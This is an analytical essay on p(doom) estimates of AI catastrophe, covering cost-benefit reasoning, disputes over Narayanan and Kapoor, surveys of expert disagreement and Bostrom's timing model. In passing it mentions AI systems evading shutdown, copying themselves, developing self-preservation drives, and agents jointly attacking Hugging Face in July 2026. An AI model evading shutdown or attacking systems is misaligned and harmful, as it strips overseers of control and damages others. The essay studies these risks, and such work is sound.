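A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. Put the damage from the catastrophe at $100 trillion, very roughly a year of the world's output. If p is the probability without the rule, the expected benefit is

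0.1 × p × $100 trillion = p × $10 trillion.

This is more than the cost whenever p is above 0.1%. Unless a government doubts that the rule would work or has some other objection to it, rejecting the rule means acting as if p were below 0.1%, even if the government never mentions a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rules would work. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that we often don't know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, for instance, a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who depends on it. Suppose the safety rule has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it then cuts the risk by only 2%, and it is worth its cost only if p is above 0.5%. If the two chances are equal, the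 rule doesn't reduce the risk on average, so no value of p can justify it.

In that case, finding out what the rule would do is more useful than arguing about p. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that AI lacks a clear baseline for measuring a rule's effect. A country can estimate what its carbon emissions would be without a climate policy. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so it is hard to say how dangerous AI would be without any safety work.

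This uncertainty doesn't favor either side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another commenter asks how they can know that if nobody can forecast such things. Their claim only compares two policies, which is easier than measuring the total risk, but the comparison still depends on how governments, companies and future AI systems will behave, and they have no past frequencies or reliable theory for that either.

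### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. Hospitals already follow his principle. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

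Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

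Neither side had many past launches to count, so the engineers' figure was partly a judgment, and it was much better than management's. Price uses the case to argue that the difference between "objective" probabilities and expert opinion is one of degree. But the engineers who warned about the seals had worked on those rockets and had seen the danger six months earlier. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence, and Price grants that the link between expert and machine is much less direct for AI.

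Price bases an acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths.

It is very hard to be confident that the risk from AI is below that limit. Suppose you think there is only one chance in a thousand that the researchers who say 10% are right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Your own probability is then 0.001 × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms don't justify dismissing the danger, because an estimate they have shown to be unreliable could be too low as well as too high. The weak point in this argument is the one-in-a-thousand figure, since Ed might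 have picked the same figure for a theory about supervolcanoes that deserved one in a billion.

One objection is that a low enough bar would rule out almost everything. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the sum. If the sum grows faster than the probability you assign to his promise shrinks, the expected value of handing over the wallet eventually exceeds the value of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the claim that extinction matters more than anything else because it would prevent all future lives.

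Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He also says the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

The second answer is weaker than it looks, since a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as he can promise a large fortune. Price needs the first answer to explain why the claims deserve any weight. He points out that some of the leading scientists in the field are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these scientists know about AI but have no special evidence about extinction.

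The problem also shrinks if we count only people alive now. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which we can ignore. If we add 10³⁰ possible future people, the same chance comes to 10¹⁸ expected deaths, over a hundred million times the present population, and outweighs every other concern. A 1% risk is alarming whether or not we count future people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it would justify drastic measures if the 1% estimate had any basis.

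### Who has to justify what

Price's standard is for taking a warning seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is for forcing people to act on it. Both could be right, just as detectives investigate a death on slight suspicion but a jury needs much stronger evidence to convict.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. A ban would burden particular companies and users, who could fairly ask why they should make this sacrifice. Citing some forecasters' estimate of 3% is a poor answer if the forecasters can't explain how they reached it.

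In a more recent Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a policy needs stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of strong encryption for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. If the restrictions had stayed, the public would have lost a great deal to prevent a harm that proved manageable.

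The principle can also be used against developers. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill their children can reasonably reject the controversial belief that it won't. If the state doesn't intervene, the companies decide for everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions as needing justification, but people who never agreed to bear a risk may think that imposing it needs justification too.

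### Deciding without an agreed probability

A rough estimate of the risk is often enough to decide on a policy. The table shows the net benefits, in billions of dollars, of the $10 billion safety rule and two other invented policies. One is better monitoring for new diseases, which costs $5 billion, saves $8 billion in ordinary outbreaks and cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a hundredth. The other is a long halt to AI development, which costs $2 trillion and halves the risk.

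| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring | +3.1 | +13 | +103 |
| Safety rule | −9 | +90 | +990 |
| Long halt | −1,995 | −1,500 | +3,000 |

The monitoring is worthwhile at any probability, the rule above 0.1%, and the halt above 4%. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 0.2% and 3% therefore knows enough to adopt the rule and reject the halt. A rough number can be a serious input when the decision is the same across the whole range, so defenders don't have to make the choice the Cosmos Institute demands between rough shorthand and serious input. Someone whose range is 0.01% to 10% can be sure only about the monitoring.

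Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of the first sort. *AI as Normal Technology* calls them "no regret" policies and includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more research on AI risks and better defenses against known ones. In late 2025 they agreed on much of this list with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. Their joint statement in Asterisk is titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups had very different expectations. The three gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

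Both groups nevertheless agreed on several points without having to settle on a p(doom). They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to check them. They also agreed that governments need more technical expertise, and that existing AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over nuclear weapons or other critical systems.

"No regret" describes only what happens if a government adopts these policies and the danger turns out to be small. In the table, a government that stops at disease monitoring when the risk is 10% gives up a policy worth almost thirty times as much. A commenter on the 2024 essay makes this point by asking whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

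Other policies are helpful or harmful depending on which view of AI is correct. Open models let many more people build defenses against hackers and terrorists, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that compromise is unlikely to work here. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course. This advice is sensible if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive suddenly and reckless otherwise, so it depends on a probability that they decline to state. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

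Forecasts of nearer events can narrow the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor support them because forecasters can build a track record on them, though the events need careful definition. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds it more useful to predict quantities than to answer yes-or-no questions about rare events.

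People can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. Both think a certain warning sign, such as an AI system evading shutdown for a month, is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the sign appears, each should multiply their odds by ten. The first person's probability rises to about 1% and the second's to about 53%. They still disagree, but both would now support the safety rule from the earlier example, including the first person, who had been unsure about it. The factor of ten is a judgment, though, and two people with such different views of AI may not agree on it.

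A government could write a trigger of this kind into law, so that stricter rules apply automatically once the event occurs. The Cosmos Institute similarly recommends starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse and requiring observable milestones before committing more. But the milestone may come too late. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said on the same Harvard Kennedy School panel as Tetlock that disaster managers count it as success if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. They can work to that standard because most disasters leave time to limit the damage. For a loss of control that might be permanent, the trigger would have to occur while people can still switch the system off.

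## Whether the estimates express fear or hope

Forecasters have no sound method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they still give numbers. Many critics conclude that the numbers come from emotion, so that someone who says 30% is mainly frightened and someone who says 0.01% is mainly hopeful. This charge can mean three different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

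According to the mood version, people use a p(doom) to express a feeling, much as a patient might rate a headache at eight out of ten. Such a number isn't a forecast, so it can't be wrong. If this version is right, estimates should change with people's moods even when nothing has changed in AI. They also shouldn't depend much on the exact question, because a gloomy person has no reason to give different figures for slow and fast AI progress.

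According to the bias version, people are making a real judgment, but fear raises their estimates or hope lowers them. They would then revise their estimates in response to evidence, but unevenly. Frightened people would accept alarming news more readily than reassuring news, and hopeful people would do the reverse.

In the effect version, people choose a number for what it will do for them, such as attracting attention, showing loyalty to a group or helping a business. If so, their public and private numbers should differ, and anonymity or a reward for accuracy should change their answers.

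Finding that frightened people give high estimates would not support any of the three, because the high estimates could have caused the fear. Someone who calmly worked out that AI had a 30% chance of killing their children would be frightened afterwards.

### What predictions are for

The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists several uses of predictions besides helping people decide what to do. The most common is small talk. People also use predictions to attract attention and build a reputation, neither of which requires being right. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to predict the economy with ideas from Isaac Newton. His method didn't work especially well, but he became well known by advertising the forecasts that had succeeded.

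Harford takes a more extreme case from *Prophecy* (2026), a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. An astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. The king decided to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. This prediction could save his life even if it was wrong, because the king only had to think it might be right.

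People who warn about AI can believe their warnings and still want to change what their listeners do, as a doctor does when telling a smoker about lung cancer. To support the claim that they choose their estimates for effect, a critic would have to show that they would give a different number if nobody were listening.

Neel Nanda's behavior shows how hard it is to judge whether an estimate expresses fear or hope. He gave "at least 10%" in a campaign video in September 2026, but had earlier refused to give an interviewer any figure, explaining that he wasn't very confident in his answer and that asking people for quick figures makes the figures seem more important than they are. He may have changed his mind about whether stating a number was useful without changing his mind about the danger.

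Harford also argues that even an accurate forecast can be useless. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, someone who somehow knew the correct p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against an engineered virus or a rogue AI system.

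The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Evan Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a percentage sounds like the result of a measurement, and that because nobody has measured anything, the audience can rely only on the speaker's reputation. Her own article shows how easily such figures change when people repeat them, since it turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030".

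She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That is a good reason to distrust prophets in general, but the record would look the same even if the next prediction were correct.

Shendruk also thinks that talk of extinction benefits the industry by distracting people from harms that AI already causes, such as a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this sort of distraction in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Politicians could still be distracted, though, because they have limited time.

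Commercial gain is a weak explanation of the estimates because it fits almost any of them. The head of an AI company might give a high p(doom) to make its product seem powerful, or a low one to keep regulators away. Shendruk's own table lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "above 0%" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%. Their companies sell similar products to similar customers, so anyone who attributes the estimates to profit has to explain why the two men would choose such different figures.

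In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks most of the disagreement about AI risk is sincere and calls explanations based on self-interest "too glib". He points out that many prominent people who worry about AI have given up the chance of a fortune to do safety work that is merely well paid. Sceptics may want to get rich, but they have a much stronger interest in staying alive.

The effect version also can't easily explain why people give high figures when they have no audience. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey could gain no publicity from their individual answers, yet their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% and their mean was 16%.

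### Critics who take the danger seriously

Some of the harshest critics of p(doom) believe that AI could well kill everyone. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen called the concept "badly misleading" and wrote that its main use seemed to be marketing, since people stop and ask why when someone they respect gives a number. He had often heard people at AI companies quote their p(doom) fatalistically, as though their own choices had no effect on it.

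Nielsen thought the arguments on both sides were so weak that people were choosing their positions by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He contrasted this with time dilation, relativity's prediction that moving clocks run slow. It seems absurd at first, but the evidence was so strong that physicists had to accept it, and they never split into lasting camps. In debates about AI, he saw few people change their minds on anything important unless their friends did. He didn't entirely blame them, because going along with people you trust is often sensible when the evidence is poor.

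By 2025 he put much less weight on self-interest. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen linked the disagreement to people's professions, writing that people with certain kinds of training find a cheap, world-ending technology very plausible and others do not. Such training might give them relevant knowledge, or just a large stock of frightening examples.

One of Nielsen's observations fits the mood version well. He grew up worrying about acid rain, the ozone hole and overpopulation, and noticed that as each fear faded, another took its place. He suggests that existential worry is more or less "conserved". Gowers similarly says climate change was his "anxiety of choice" before AI. If people carry a fixed amount of dread and only change its object, their p(doom) is little evidence about AI. But people may move on to a new worry because somebody has dealt with the old one. The ozone hole, for example,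 stopped being frightening largely because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom) is more surprising, since few people are more pessimistic. *The Problem*, published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the institute's research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yet in a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that p(doom) has become "some sort of weird astrological sign" that people exchange at parties to show who they are.

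He also objects that a single number hides the speaker's reasons and what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. He adds that most people have no training in calibration, and that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage may distort it. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Commenters replied that every realistic policy leaves some risk, so anyone answering him has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which again requires probabilities.

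If people use their p(doom) to show which group they belong to, members of a group should give similar numbers, at least to one another. One commenter describes how this could happen, with people at each extreme advising others to ignore anyone at the opposite extreme. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people may be unwilling to hold or share unusual beliefs when they can easily see what those around them believe.

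A survey of people working on AI safety and governance found little sign of such conformity. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) reports that the median answer was about 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents may still have felt more pressure to agree in conversation than when filling in a survey.

P(doom) also seems unlikely to persuade outsiders. *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls it "an extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic", because opponents reply that somebody made the number up. This counts against the idea that worried people adopted p(doom) for its power to persuade, though it could still be a good way to show belonging among friends.

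From within the movement, *cutting ai safety down to size* states the bias version clearly, complaining of "p(doom) creep" among people who have lived for years on an "IV drip of fear". Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, suggests a more flattering motive, which is that people who had warned about AI for years could see themselves as humanity's potential saviors once the technology took off. Both accounts imply that the longer people spend in these circles, the more their estimates should rise beyond what the news about AI justifies. Researchers could check this by questioning the same people every year and comparing them with equally well-informed people outside the movement.

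### Wishes that lower an estimate

Besides fear, a wish to avoid responsibility could affect an estimate. Gowers admits that he resisted thinking about extinction from AI because it might bring "moral responsibilities that I would rather avoid". He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent extinction if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, and went on eating meat, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

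By his own account, Gowers avoided the evidence more than he misjudged it. His early objections seemed adequate because he hadn't looked for the replies. This sort of bias is hard to notice in oneself, since each step of the reasoning may be sensible given the little one has read.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they did. The economist Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their chances and made decisions about work and children as if they didn't have the disease.

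Low estimates can also rest on an argument. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that we should expect to solve, such as making electric cars go further on one charge, from those we shouldn't, such as bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. He puts controlling AI in the first group. He argues that the first AI systems to act independently will be clumsy, so they will misbehave in small and obvious ways, and programmers can correct them before they become capable of worse. He also argues that different AI systems will restrain one another.

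The comparison with cars is weak, because engineers could measure a steady increase in range and nobody has a comparable measure of control. The idea that AI systems would restrain one another also looks weaker since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. But Agar's optimism is more than a hopeful mood, because it includes claims that such events can count against.

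### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI risk only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of this idea that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

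At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each median had moved towards the other by about a fifth of its original value, but the higher was still about 170 times the lower. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

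Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

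The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. This counts against the mood version, because people who were simply cheerful would be unlikely to give such disasters a 30% chance. Many sceptics also found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high, though these were much lower. A defender of the bias version could reply that people can judge a disaster centuries away calmly because it doesn't frighten them, and that the groups' estimates diverge only when the danger falls within their own lifetimes.

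Both groups could also name observations that would change their minds. Sceptics looked for real AI systems seeking power or for new lethal technologies, while the concerned group looked more for progress in alignment research. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement came from beliefs that events before 2030 were unlikely to settle.

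Some of those beliefs concern how the world works. Sceptics started from the assumption that it usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that humans have driven many species extinct. One commenter on the results suggests that the two positions could cause this difference rather than result from it. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can just point to the past, but someone who predicts a break has to explain how it will happen.

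Another commenter thinks the concerned participants are more likely to be biased. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that belief is hard to give up. A superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This argument has some merit, but superforecasters also have a reputation for sober judgment to protect, and they may share the wish for a quiet conscience that Gowers describes.

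Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much emotion and personality contributed. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they may be more conscientious, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With only 22 people, the study couldn't test either idea. It found that both groups would change their estimates considerably if their peers changed theirs. Either the influence of Nielsen's "tribe" or a reasonable decision to trust well-informed colleagues could explain this.

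### Familiarity with the arguments

Other researchers have looked at whether people's estimates depend on how much they know about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in AI, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off and that would have no goals of its own. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

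Many respondents knew little about research on AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal will tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as survival. Respondents who knew less about safety were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

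Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who find the subject silly are also less likely to read about it, and others may avoid it for the same reason as Gowers. In both cases, people with low familiarity would still tend to be less concerned even if reading more changed nobody's mind.

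Respondents who wanted to build advanced AI soon also agreed more strongly that we can always turn it off. Their average agreement was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. Wishful thinking could explain this difference, but so could prudence, since people who believe AI can be reliably turned off have less reason to delay it.

Field also tried to change people's views by giving each person one of four texts to read. One was a vivid, emotional account of the near future, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If emotion strongly affected the answers, the vivid text should have raised concern more, but reactions to the two were similar. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

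A live event seems to have had more influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physics teacher Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. The audience chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event.

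The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who already knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimate.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
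| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who were responding to arguments would show this pattern, since the arguments were new only to the newcomers. But the newcomers may instead have been frightened for the first time, or felt that the speaker expected them to be alarmed. The fall among experts could easily be chance, since only two of the ten changed their answers. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time.

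Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They could have separated the effects of argument and emotion by presenting the same reasons to one audience in a dull voice and showing another a frightening film with no reasons in it.

### Who enters the field

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in 2024, and 70% of American voters in 2023. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely to attend the talk.

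People sort themselves into careers in the same way. Imagine 1,000 AI graduates, of whom 900 put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. The average is 4.8%. Now suppose that 1% of the first group and half of the second go into AI safety. The field then has 9 people at 2% and 50 at 30%, with an average of about 26%. The graduates who do other work average about 3.5%. The safety researchers' average is more than seven times as high, although nobody has changed their mind or let emotion affect their judgment.

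Selection therefore raises the average estimate in the safety field and lowers it among people who build AI, since some people who think AI is too dangerous refuse to build it. The average for a profession partly measures who joined, though this doesn't show that the individuals in either group are wrong. A hundred worried safety researchers are weaker evidence of danger than a hundred worried people picked at random from all AI researchers.

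To tell selection from emotion, researchers would need people's estimates from before they chose a career. If the estimates were already high, selection explains the difference. If they rose only afterwards, the cause could be fear, pressure from colleagues or better knowledge of the subject. Fear may also have led someone to choose the career without distorting their estimate.

### What a motive can show

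Even if a critic proved that a researcher gives high estimates out of fear, the danger could still be real, just as a smoke alarm with faulty wiring may go off during a fire. The researcher's warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the researcher is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

Suppose you start with a 2% probability that the danger is serious. The researcher would warn you 90% of the time if it were and, being fearful, 45% of the time if it weren't. A warning then doubles your odds and raises your probability to about 3.9%. If the researcher would warn you 90% of the time in either case, the warning isn't evidence, and your probability should stay at 2%. It should fall below 2% only if the researcher were more likely to warn you when the danger wasn't serious, and fear rarely has that effect.

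The same goes for hope. If an executive would call AI safe whatever the evidence, we should ignore the reassurance, but we shouldn't treat it as a sign of danger.

The claim that the estimates only express mood is stronger than this, and most of the evidence is against it. LEAP's experts gave a much higher risk for rapid AI progress than for slow progress. The safety and governance workers surveyed in 2021 put the risk at about 5% over the next 50 years, but at about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. People who were only expressing dread would have little reason to distinguish these cases. Still, Carlsmith's estimate varied partly with his mood, so mood can affect even a carefully considered estimate.

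*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes a test for the whole movement. If life in 2028 feels basically the same as when the essay appeared, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Refusing would be some evidence that their worry doesn't depend on events. But "feels" is too vague to settle the argument, and after the break-ins of July 2026, few worried people are likely to agree that nothing has changed.

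A 1983 experiment by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggests a better test. They had people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The story raised estimates for unrelated causes about as much as for similar ones. Somebody could give AI researchers a sad story about a house fire, for example, and then ask for their p(doom). If their answers rose as much as they do after real news about AI, that would strongly support the mood version. A cheerful story would test the optimists in the same way.

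## The risk of not developing advanced AI

Even a correct p(doom) wouldn't be enough to decide whether to build superintelligence, because people also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Nick Bostrom, who once warned that an invention might destroy the civilization that makes it, now uses that figure to argue for going ahead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because humanity can't safely decline to play.

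Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would cure all diseases and reverse aging. The LEAP panel attributed part of this century's catastrophe risk to causes other than AI, and superintelligence might reduce that part by helping governments avoid wars and stop engineered epidemics. It might also speed up economic growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that a fully automated economy could grow about as fast as computing power, which they estimate grows 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, output doubles roughly every three years. These benefits are as speculative as the catastrophe, because both depend on how a system that doesn't exist yet would behave.

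Delaying superintelligence would postpone its benefits rather than give them up permanently, as never building it would. The harm from a delay is therefore limited to what happens in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a model in which the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, in this case those already alive. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.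 People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. Bostrom told a critic in the comments that it is "not meant to show" that a 97% risk is acceptable.

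The high threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. If a successful launch instead had a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold about 25%. Better health and greater wealth matter much less. Making life during the 1,400 years twice as good would raise the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

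Life expectancy is also a poor guide to which gambles people would accept. As Bostrom says, few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The critic in the comments added that the model would equally justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the killing would also leave a terrible inequality between the dead and the living. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

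### What a year's delay costs

The case for launching immediately weakens once waiting can make the launch safer. Let d be the share of living people who would die during a year's wait, P the risk from launching now and P′ the risk from launching a year later. On average, a launch now saves a fraction 1 − P of the people alive today, and a launch next year saves (1 − d)(1 − P′). Waiting saves more people if

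P − P′ > d × (1 − P′).

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Waiting a year therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points times the chance of surviving the later launch. If the risk is 20% now, it would have to fall below about 19.4%. If the risk is already under 0.76%, a year's wait would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely.

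This calculation assumes that a successful launch saves everyone still alive. If new treatments took ten years to reach patients, delaying the launch by a year would still add about a year's deaths, because the treatments would arrive a year later.

The answer depends on a person's age. The table shows how much a year's wait would have to reduce a 20% risk to be worthwhile.

| Whose survival counts | Chance of dying during the year | Reduction needed |
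|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Everyone alive today | 0.76% | 0.6 points |
| Everyone alive today, at the death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2.1 points |
| An 80-year-old in a rich country | about 5% | about 4 points |

An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old could therefore agree about the danger and disagree about when to launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that many old people still value living longer, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren.

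### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's main model uses essentially the same comparison and assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay is short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

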